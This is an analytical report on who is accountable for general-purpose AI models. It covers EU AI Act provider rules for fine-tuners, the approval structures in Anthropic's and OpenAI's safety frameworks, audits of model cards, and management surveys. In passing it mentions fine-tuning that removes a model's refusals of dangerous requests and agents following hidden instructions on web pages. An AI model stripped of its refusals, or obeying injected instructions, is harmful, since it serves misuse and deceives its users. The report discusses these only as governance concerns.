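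The middle row shows a drawback of the fallback threshold. A modifier that changed the model very little can become a provider because the lab kept its training figures secret. The modifier can avoid this by estimating those figures, since the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. But a company that cannot find out even roughly how much data the lab used may have to use the lower threshold.

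A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification. The provider documents what it changed, publishes a summary of the data it added and applies a copyright policy to that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, because in the Commission's view the original lab cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

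That reasoning could apply to small modifications too. A modifier might use a fairly small dataset to remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, changing its systemic risk with very little compute. Under the guidelines, such a modifier could still become a provider, because the rule is about significant change and the one-third figure is only an indicator. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically" when they exceed one third, and a company reading it would reasonably conclude that a small fine-tune never makes it a provider. The guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

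The official page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025 and shows no later version. Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under these answers, duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the result.

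The fallback figures could still change. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission raised the general-purpose threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 between its preliminary approach and the final guidelines. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year. The light fine-tune would still be below a third of the earlier 10^22 threshold.

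### Who documents a smaller change?

Most fine-tuning falls below the threshold for creating a new provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must update the model's documentation in these cases. The modified model may have different biases and risks, but its documentation still describes the old version. Orrick, a law firm, takes this silence to imply that the original lab remains responsible unless the modifier releases the model under its own name.

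That reading is open to doubt, because under the guidelines later development counts as part of the original model only when the lab does it or has it done. How the fine-tuning happens may also matter. If the vendor uploads its records to the lab's servers and the lab keeps control of the model's parameters, the Commission may regard the lab as the modifier, and the lab would then have to update its own documentation. If the vendor downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its own computers, the lab may never learn of the change.

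The Act does not require the vendor to tell the lab about fine-tuning. Orrick therefore advises labs to write contracts that require prompt reports of any fine-tuning, grant audit rights, and provide compensation if the modifier's breach leads to a fine. This is harder for labs that release open-source models, because they could lose the Act's open-source exemption if they impose too many conditions. The guidelines also do not specify whether several small modifications count together towards the one-third threshold, so Orrick recommends keeping a running total.

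The gap is narrower in the hiring case because the vendor is already the provider of a high-risk tool, so it must check and document its hiring records under the rules for systems. The gap matters more for a company that fine-tunes a model for a use the Act does not class as high-risk, such as a customer service chatbot, because no similar duty applies to its training data.

Lowering the threshold to fix this could turn thousands of small companies into providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's FAQ defends the high threshold on the grounds that it lets most developers build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden". There are far fewer original models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations. A regulator can track a few hundred models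 much more easily than every company that has fine-tuned one.

The objection is convincing for models with systemic risk, because a new provider takes on heavy duties. It is weaker for other models, where the duties cover only the modification. Even then, a small company would need a copyright policy and, if it is outside the EU, a representative there.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose replacing the compute test with one that combines compute with a check for new or greater risks. In their hypothetical example, a model fine-tuned on news reports about misconduct at one institution falsely accuses a law professor who works there. The fine-tuning might use very little compute, but a check for new risks could catch the problem. They would simplify compliance for small firms without reducing their liability. They also want the lab to test the base model on standard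 benchmarks and the modifier to test the adapted version in its intended use. If the lab keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can rerun the request that led to harm on both versions and see which company's work caused the harm.

Their test would take more judgement to apply than a compute threshold, and a small firm might not know which risks to look for. A simpler rule could close the documentation gap without making anyone a new provider. Whoever fine-tunes a general-purpose model and passes it on would have to attach a short note listing the data they added, the tests they ran and a person to contact. Many companies may already have most of this information. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* advises modifiers below the threshold to record why their changes do not make them providers, which is hard to do without describing the changes.

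## What AI companies publish about who is responsible

The EU AI Act determines which company is the provider of a model, but seldom which person there decides to release it. Some companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and who approves their decisions. Anthropic has two people approve its risk assessments, while OpenAI gives every final decision to one person.

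Both frameworks cover a narrow range of dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A vendor that wants to know who at its lab checked a model for bias against older job applicants probably won't find the answer in a safety framework.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

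| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, when they approve a risk report. The officer also approves "relevant" individual decisions. | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who approves further training? | As for a release | The same person, for models that might pose severe risks during development |
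| Who approves internal use? | As for a release. The next risk report explains decisions made since the last one. | The same person, for agents that are much more capable than earlier ones |
| Who else can stop a release? | The board and a trust, but the policy requires their approval in only one situation | The board, which can reverse a decision |
| Who monitors the model afterwards? | No specific post. The officer oversees the whole policy. | No specific post. An advisory group oversees the whole framework. |
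| Who owns data sourcing? | Nobody listed | Nobody listed |
| Who owns fine-tuning by customers? | Nobody listed | Allowing it can trigger a new review, but nobody is listed as owner of the results |
| Does the document name the people? | No, only posts | No, only posts and groups |

Anthropic's process centres on a risk report that it publishes every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Their joint approval applies to reports, so it is less clear whether the chief executive must also approve a model released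 between reports.

The board and the trust must give their own approval if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to that already posed by other companies' models. This extra check is sensible because any company could argue that its rivals would do the same thing anyway. But the policy does not specify who judges whether a case relies on that argument heavily enough to require their approval.

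Smith and Erwin's charting rules allow only one A (accountable) per task, so they would object to giving an A to both the chief executive and the officer. A second approver is still useful if that person can refuse, and the officer's duty to approve decisions suggests that the officer can. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and does not cover who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them.

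The officer also has several jobs that the three lines model would separate. The same person implements the policy, interprets it, helps decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and receives staff reports of possible breaches. Anthropic partly limits this conflict of interest. Staff can instead report to at least one executive who does not work for the officer, and any complaint about the officer's conduct must also go to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

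The standard these two people are held to has also become looser. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A rewrite in February 2026 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone. The chief executive and the officer now mostly have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and it is harder to show that they judged wrongly than that they missed a fixed requirement. However, Anthropic must now publish its reasoning, which gives critics more to examine.

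OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. Its Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designated person makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group's chair and members are also appointed by the leadership they advise.

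An outsider can therefore tell which position is responsible for a release, unless the chief executive has delegated the decision. The people involved are harder to identify. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, reported that the new framework did not list the advisory group's members. A company spokesperson said that an employee named Agarwal had been leading the group for two months.

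OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, including a decision to release a model, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information. Reversing a release is much less effective if OpenAI has already published the model's parameters, because anyone could have copied them.

The directors also have an obligation that OpenAI cannot drop by rewriting its own policy. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers the most important to be that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity when they make safety and security decisions. This gives the directors a standard to meet and makes them answerable to the attorneys general. As the group describes it, the concession covers directors, so it does not clearly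 bind a chief executive who makes the first decision.

### Stages without an owner

Neither framework names an owner for data sourcing, although both companies treat data as a safety matter. OpenAI lists filtering the training data as a possible safeguard. Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to check it for problems, including training data that conflicts with the constitution, its public document on how its models should behave. Someone at each company presumably does this kind of work already, but outsiders cannot tell who would be responsible if a filter failed.

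OpenAI's framework treats letting customers fine-tune an existing model as a significant change in how the company offers it. This requires a new review if the old reports on the model's abilities and safeguards no longer apply. The rule covers the decision to allow fine-tuning but not the models that customers then make. If the hiring tool's vendor fine-tuned such a model, the framework would not make anyone at OpenAI responsible for checking the result.

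OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organises its safeguards by stage, with sandboxes (isolated computer environments) during research, tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A responsibility chart combining the two documents would list the chief executive as accountable for approvals, but would list no one as accountable for many of the daily tasks.

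### Companies in place of people

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. Its section on the allocation of responsibility mostly assigns responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models). OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code of Practice. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

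A regulator can use this to work out which company to fine. But under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive makes the release decision and its board can reverse it. Neither document specifies whether the Irish directors could keep a model off the EU market. If they could not, they would be accountable for a risk they had no authority to stop.

OpenAI's document does not identify who holds the other three responsibilities in Commitment 8: ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also states that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for internal use, without specifying who approves it. The document is only the public summary of OpenAI's framework for the Code, and the full version may be more detailed.

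Companies could publish a fuller version. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, written by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It has separate parts for defining responsibilities, allocating resources, promoting a healthy risk culture and preparing for serious incidents. METR does not recommend the template as good practice, and a company that copied it would still have to fill in the posts.

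### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Published roles can go out of date quickly. In May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework listed the Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to it. In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk.

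OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversees this work.

In both accounts, each subject has its own leader. Accountability depends more on whether anyone considers the subjects together, for example when a model's hacking skills would help someone steal research on dangerous viruses. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now did this, but OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does. If so, she comes closest to being the accountable owner of OpenAI's risk assessments. Under the April 2025 framework, the head of the safety organisation helps oversee the process but cannot stop a release, so Jain would not be the accountable owner of the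 release itself.

These roles could change again. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability, which requires safeguards even during development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet that threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

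### Comparisons across companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a feature that companies' policies share. It defines accountability as an intention to set up internal and external oversight so that the company carries out its policy properly. A company can meet this definition without giving any one person the power to stop a release. METR also notes that each policy takes a distinct approach.

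Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety measure in a draft of the Code. For most measures they found passages from at least five companies, which suggests that most of the Code's requirements were not entirely new. Stelling and colleagues point out that this does not show the companies comply. A passage promising clear roles, for example, would count as relevant even if the company never filled them.

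Signing the Code creates a stronger expectation than publishing a framework, because the EU's AI Office can then ask the company about its commitments. The European Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance with the EU AI Act in some other way.

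### State laws in the United States

Three US states have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks or submit to other checks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI presented its Frontier Governance Framework partly as a response to this law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements:

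| Law | Main duties | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The company |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The company, if its annual revenue is over $500 million |
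| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | The company |

None of the duties in the table requires a company to make a senior person accountable for a model. SB 53 comes closest by requiring the published framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it, but a company could satisfy this by describing a committee. Some countries have stricter rules for banks, which make named executives answer to the regulator for particular areas.

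The Illinois audits may be more useful here than the publication requirements. An auditor with access to internal records could ask who approved a release and whether that person had seen the test results. Whether auditors do this will depend on how the state and the companies define the scope of an audit. A narrow audit might confirm only that the framework exists and that the company followed its written steps.

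### Checking the promises

A published framework lets journalists, employees and regulators point out when a company breaks a promise, but it is poor evidence of who makes the decisions. For example, a company's head of product might set a launch date and tell customers, and the chief executive and the safety officer might then approve the risk report a week before the launch. The published documents would look the same if those two had spent a month deciding whether to cancel the launch.

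Outside evaluators can see more, but companies often control what the evaluators publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post about its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered their most capable internal models. Such approval protects trade secrets and does not mean that a company changed METR's conclusions. But readers can't tell what METR left out, and a company would have good reason to withhold evidence that its own approval process had failed.

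Anthropic has promised to let outside reviewers of its risk reports publish what they like, including criticism of how the company handled the review, as long as they keep confidential information secret. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company commits to such a review only when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

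*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies have since changed their safety practices. It also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, for example about computing power and test results, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Records of who approved a release would be easier to check, since the Commission could ask for them.

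### A dispute over what a safety researcher's job includes

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

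The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher's job may include explaining a model to an outside evaluator, while a different person has to approve the release of sensitive details. A responsibility chart would list these as two tasks, "answer the evaluator's questions" and "approve what the evaluator may learn". The researcher might be responsible (R) for the first and only consulted (C) on the second. The published accounts do not include the messages or the policies that OpenAI applied, so an outsider cannot tell whether the researchers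 broke a clear rule or OpenAI had none.

OpenAI's published frameworks don't specify what a researcher may tell an outside evaluator without asking first. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company works with third parties to evaluate some models, and any employee can raise concerns about violations through an internal policy. If it was unclear what needed approval, a cautious researcher would hold back even information they were free to share, and the evaluator would lose some of what makes an outside evaluation useful.

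In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for talking with employees, publishing and resolving disputes. These protocols could prevent a similar conflict if they identify who approves disclosing sensitive information and how quickly that person must answer.

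## Audits of model cards and datasheets

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic leave out most of the people who work on data and fine-tuning. Model cards and datasheets could include them. A model card describes one model, and a datasheet records who made a dataset, how they made it and who maintains it. Developers can include both in a handover, and researchers can audit the many that are public.

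### What the original proposals asked for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They were mainly concerned with performance, and wanted developers to publish separate results for different groups of people because a good average can hide a high error rate for, say, older women. Only two prompts, both under model details, concern who is responsible. They cover the "person or organization" that developed the model and an address for questions.

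Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their questions run from the reasons for creating a dataset to its maintenance, and go further than the model card in identifying people. In the hiring case, the two documents could help like this:

| Document | Prompt | How it could help at a handover |
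|---|---|---|
| Model card | Who developed the model? | The vendor knows which lab stands behind the stated limits. |
| Model card | Where can people send questions? | The vendor can ask whether the lab tested the model on judging people. |
| Model card | Which uses are out of scope? | The retailer learns that the tool is not meant for shop staff. |
| Datasheet | Who created the dataset, and on whose behalf? | The training team can find whoever chose the filters. |
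| Datasheet | Who funded it? | The training team can spot a conflict of interest. |
| Datasheet | Who maintains it, and how can people contact its owner? | Someone who notices that writing by non-native speakers is missing can report it. |
| Datasheet | How will users learn that a version is obsolete? | The lab can stop training on faulty data. |

Neither the model card proposal nor the datasheet proposal requires anyone to answer its questions. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may keep sensitive details private and that it may be impossible to describe the training data. Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, or as a way to track where data came from. They tested their questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped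 in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they also removed direct questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations.

A datasheet is a weak way to assign responsibility for maintenance if the person who fills it in does not control the dataset. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, dropped the question of whether older versions would still be supported. Its designers reasoned that the expert completing the form was not responsible for this. That was fair to the expert, but the form also stopped asking directly who maintained the dataset. It only invited the expert to add any available information, so the maintainer's name was easy to leave out.

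### System cards and the Code's form

Companies that make the most capable models now often publish system cards, which are longer than model cards and can cover a product's safeguards and tools as well as its model. A system card for an AI agent might report how often the agent followed hidden instructions on a web page, a rate that depends on the tools it can use.

The EU Code of Practice includes a model documentation form. It begins with the provider's legal name, which is more useful to a regulator than a brand or a user name. A provider that built its model by modifying an earlier one must also list the earlier model. Other entries cover the training data, computing power and energy use. The form marks which information is for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Signatories must keep the documentation up to date and keep old versions for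 ten years after the model's release.

A vendor could therefore learn which earlier models its lab had built on, even if the lab's public card omitted them. But the form identifies a company, not the person who approved the model, and it covers only general-purpose models. High-risk providers have a separate duty to keep technical documentation, which applies to the vendor's ranking tool.

### What developers fill in

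Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, and each model's page displays its card if it has one. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) took a similar approach to 100 cards and sorted their contents into 11 categories. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 60% listed out-of-scope uses. None of the categories concerns who made the model or who maintains it, so a card could cover all of them without telling users whom to contact.

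The best-known models may have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 cards of popular models and found that 12 had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The median card in the sample had about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models generally, so the sample probably overstates how well popular models are documented.

These studies did not follow a card from one model to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did this with data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models, linking adapted models to the "parents" they came from. About 67% of all the models had a card. Almost every model with a known parent or child had one, but the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's. About 30% of adapted models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which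 suggests that software wrote at least part of the text.

The conditions on a model's use can also disappear when someone adapts the model. The licence changed in about 15% of some 320,000 parent–child pairs, often to a more permissive one. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on an adapted model to include the terms. When the licence on an adapted Gemma model changed, the new one most often had no such conditions. Later users might never learn which uses the original maker had forbidden.

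A short card can still be adequate if it links to a fuller one. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that the cards of adapted models often extend the parent model's card, though it does not measure how often. This could be consistent with Laufer and colleagues' findings on length and stock phrases if established companies extend the original card while hobbyists publish whatever their software generates. Laufer and colleagues did not measure whether cards named an owner, so it is still unclear how often a maintainer's name remains on the card after fine-tuning.

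### Audits of companies and agents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than individual model cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, covers what 13 companies disclosed on 100 indicators, such as the main sources of their training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

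The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. A vendor would therefore often find little public information about a lab's training data.

The fall in the average score overstates how much companies have changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort companies put into reporting. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

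Documentation is worse for agents, which companies often build on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, and all four come from companies that also make the underlying model.

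In HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the software that turns it into an agent, and the customer decides what the agent does and which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn of "accountability diffusion" in such arrangements and say that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers. If an agent built this way sent rejection letters to the wrong applicants, OpenAI's system card would probably not help anyone find out why.

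A second annotator reviewed every entry in the index, and the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index therefore relies almost entirely on public information, and the researchers distinguish "None found" from "None", since a company that sells agents to businesses may share its test results privately with customers.

### Tracing a CV ranker back through its cards

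Hugging Face hosts *AQUABOT/sbert-resume-ranking*, a small model that does part of the hiring tool's job. It converts job requirements and CVs into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. According to its card, it is a fine-tuned version of another model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The card also gives test scores and training settings, which imply a training set of about 4,000 pairs of texts if training ran on one processor.

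The card does not identify the dataset, so an employer cannot tell whose CVs it contains, who labelled them as good or bad matches, or whether the applicants had agreed to their use. The card gives no contact, and the only sign of an owner is the account name, AQUABOT. One set of instructions for loading the model still has a placeholder where the model's name should be.

The parent model's card is much better. Superlinked's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a software company's reference page, describes the parent as the most downloaded model of its kind on Hugging Face. A copy of the card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, states that a team developed the model during a community week organised by Hugging Face, using about a billion sentence pairs. Tags on the official Hugging Face page list data sources such as Yahoo Answers and WikiHow. The card also gives the intended uses and notes that the model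 cuts off long texts by default, which matters for CVs.

For details of the earlier training, another copy of the card refers readers to the card of the model's parent, nreimers/MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased. That card, Hugging Face's *MiniLM*, contains only a licence and one sentence, which describes the model as a Microsoft model with every second layer removed. In *model documentation*, a user called nazneen proposed a fuller version that credits the model to Nils Reimers but gives "More information needed" for both training data and contact.

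The last card, Microsoft's *MiniLM*, describes a small model that the company trained to imitate a larger in-house one. It refers readers to a code repository for training details and lists no contact.

| Model | Owner shown | Data source on the card | Contact on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | An account name | None for the CVs | None |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | A project team | Listed | A link to the project's forum thread |
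| nreimers/MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased | One person's account | None | None |
| microsoft/MiniLM-L12-H384-uncased | Microsoft | None, only a link to the code repository | None |

The CV ranker, the newest step and the one that involves job applicants, has no stated data source, contact or identifiable owner. Information about the data behind the original language training is missing from two steps earlier, starting at the one-sentence card. Users can post questions on a model's public Community tab, but nobody has to answer. In late 2024, Hugging Face still listed nazneen's proposal among the Reimers model's discussions, about two years after nazneen opened it.

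One chain of models cannot show how common such gaps are, and there is no sign that any employer uses this ranker. But the owner may be missing partly because the card follows a template. The card of another model fine-tuned from the same parent, Hugging Face's *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, has a similar layout. Its model description lists the model type, the parent and several technical properties, but no developer. If the software that generates these cards required a contact, many more cards would have one.

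### Does a record make anyone accountable?

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. Gebru and colleagues expected datasheets to increase accountability as well as transparency. These expectations are reasonable, because a lab that has published a model's limits cannot deny that it knew of them, and a vendor that ignored them cannot easily claim ignorance.

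One objection to model cards and datasheets is that they record facts without making anyone responsible. A company can complete the "person or organization" entry with its own name, and the contact may be a support inbox whose staff cannot withdraw the model. In the terms of a responsibility chart, a model card might identify who did the work (R) but would rarely identify who approved the release (A). Model cards may also be of little use to the people a model harms. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than those affected by a model's output. For example, a rejected applicant usually does not know which model ranked her, so she cannot look up its card.

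However, an accountable owner can do little without records. Suppose the vendor had built its tool on the AQUABOT model and then appointed a test lead to answer for its error rates. If an applicant complained that the training data included her CV, the test lead could not check. The vendor would also struggle to meet its duty under the EU AI Act to examine the data's origin. It could appoint an owner quickly, but it might never find out where 4,000 old CVs came from. Similarly, if a maintainer withdraws a dataset, a lab that kept no record of using it will not know that its models are affected.

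The objection is right about most current cards, but it is a reason to add to them. It would help a lot to include the job title of whoever approved the release and a working address for whoever can withdraw the model. The company can keep the person's name in its own files. A developer could also add the date when somebody last checked the address. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few extra datasheet questions about security. A working contact is especially important there, because someone who discovers that an attacker has tampered with a dataset needs to reach a person who can take it down.

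Companies may resist publishing these entries. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose a company to legal risk, and a named approver would be an obvious person to sue or harass. A company could instead give the information only to customers and regulators.

### What public cards cannot show

A company's internal records may be much fuller than its public cards. For the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what was already public. According to Wan and colleagues, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Most of the companies probably had this information already. A blank entry on a public card may likewise mean that the developer knows the answer and has chosen not to publish it.

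Audits can make documentation look better than it is, because most of them check that a section exists without checking that it is accurate. A card might list a contact who left the company two years ago, and an auditor counting entries would mark that one complete.

A better audit would start with a released model and ask the company who approved its training data, who can withdraw the model and which later models depend on it. The auditor would then ask those people whether they knew they had the job. Companies would have to cooperate, so a regulator or a paid auditor is more likely to manage this than a university team working from public pages. The annual audits under the Illinois law could include this check.

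## Surveys and interviews on who owns AI at work

Public cards can't show how a company divides the work, so researchers have to ask its employees. Since 2025, consultancies, software vendors and professional associations have asked thousands of managers who is responsible for AI. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reported a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked.

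### How many organisations have an owner

Nearly all senior managers can point to some kind of owner. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gives the results of a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories. KPMG asked them who was "ultimately accountable" for business decisions that people make, or AI carries out, using AI outputs. The answers were:

- a named top executive, such as the chief operating officer: 29%
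- the chief executive or the executive committee: 24%
- the head of the business unit or function using the AI: 15%
- a central AI governance or risk committee: 13%
- several roles or teams together: 13%
- unclear or not formally defined: 3%

Far fewer of them have one person as the accountable owner. The first and third answers each refer to one person, and together they make up 44%. The second answer combines a person with a committee, so the total would be 68% if everyone who chose it meant the chief executive.

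The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly review of AI, includes a survey run with the consultancy McKinsey on which business function has the main responsibility for AI governance. Information security was the most common answer in 2025 at 21%, followed by risk and compliance at 19%, AI-specific governance roles at 17%, and data and analytics at 13%. Only 5% had no such function, down from 9% in 2024. These answers don't show whether a particular person is responsible, since a company can truthfully answer "information security" when nobody in that department has the authority to stop a model.

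The report's chart shows that the share of organisations that give AI-specific governance roles the main responsibility rose from 14% to 17%. The highlights in the same chapter state that these roles "grew 17%" in 2025, and IAPP repeated the figure as a sign that the profession is maturing, but nobody counted the jobs.

The 5% figure for organisations without a responsible function is probably too low. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the latest survey covered about 500 organisations, and respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. A company where nobody does this work would have had few people eligible to answer. The survey also had no responses from China.

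Company size and country may matter too. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) covers 204 leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 32% pointed to the chief executive or executive committee and 34% to a named top executive. Both shares are higher than in the global survey, which was mostly limited to companies with revenue of $50 million or more. The comparison can't separate the effects of size and country.

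### Different questions produce different owners

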